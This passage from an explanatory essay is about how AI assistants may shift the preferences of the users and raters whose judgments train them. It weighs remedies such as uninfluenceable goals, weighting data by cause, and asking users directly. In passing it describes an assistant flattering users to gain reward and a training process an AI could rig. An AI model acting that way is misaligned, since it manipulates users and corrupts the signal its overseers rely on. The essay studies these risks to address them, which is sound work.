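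Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. A system can't change a goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. Its goal could instead be what someone *would have* written in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. Writing its own message would then not change the goal.

Training only on the first batch of preference data prevents the assistant from influencing the data, but the data goes out of date. If the developer trains only on the latest batch, the assistant can influence the data it is trained on. A third option is to train toward the preferences people would have without the assistant. This target stays current, but the developer can only estimate it.

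An uninfluenceable goal doesn't protect people from influence. If an assistant's permanent goal is to make users smile, it can't change that goal, but training still rewards it for flattering them. The goal also has to be defined very precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer would have to give up much of its ability to correct mistakes. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way.

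### Weighting by cause

Discounting data by age gives a mistaken label and an outdated taste the same weight if they date from the same week. Weighting by cause instead bases each judgment's weight on why it differs from others.

The 12-point fall in the car example shows how the other methods could contribute to this. Based on the panel, 5 points come from outside causes, such as the price of repairs. Suppose interviews suggest that another 4 points came from users learning that the assistant can ask for the mileage itself, and the last 3 from users getting used to brisk verdicts. A developer who accepts every cause except the last would train toward 71%.

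A 20% anchor would give nearly the same figure here, 70.4%. But it would also give 70.4% if better information about cars caused the entire fall, and the right figure would then be 68%. Weighting by cause can distinguish the two cases if the developer knows the causes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that available datasets often include the date of a judgment but don't reliably identify the rater. The datasets usually lack records of what raters had seen before, how long they had been working and what state they were in.

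Developers could start recording how much each rater uses assistants, and for what. This would somewhat reduce raters' privacy and wouldn't help with judgments from 2021. The method works best where the cause is obvious from the label, as when OpenAI found that annotators had favoured replies with a US hotline number. It is much harder to apply to tastes, because the evidence about causes comes largely from raters' own explanations, and Wu's experiment gives good reason to distrust those.

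### Who still decides

Using old judgments only as a test set largely avoids the charge of paternalism, because users still get an assistant trained on what they currently want. But someone has to decide what to do when the test shows that the assistant has moved away from the old judgments. If the developer always restores the old style, the test set ties the assistant to old preferences much as training on them would.

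Using the comparison panel for measurement is equally harmless, but using it as a training target gives people who rarely use the assistant authority over those who use it every day. Users could object to this just as they could to the raters of 2021, and perhaps more strongly, since many people on the panel may have avoided AI because they dislike it. Using natural preference shifts raises a similar problem because the developer has to choose a baseline. A developer who compares its assistant with a human tutor will approve of different changes from one who compares it with nothing.

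An uninfluenceable goal may be the most paternalistic of these options if the developer defines it without consulting users. When users tell the assistant they have changed their minds, a process designed to ignore its own influence has to discount what they say, even if they changed for good reasons.

Repeat questioning comes closest to answering the objection because it lets people whose preferences have changed make the decision. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can't directly represent whether someone *wants* to be influenced, and suggest that letting people say so would help to identify legitimate influence. Interviewers can ask this, but the developer would still be deciding for everyone it didn't interview. It would be better to offer users the same choice, such as a setting for blunt or gentle comments with a short explanation of how tastes have shifted.

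Weighting preferences by their cause follows raters' wishes if it discounts only the preferences they disown. Giving less weight to a preference they stand by means overruling them, and even proof that the assistant caused the whole shift wouldn't settle whether the developer should do that.
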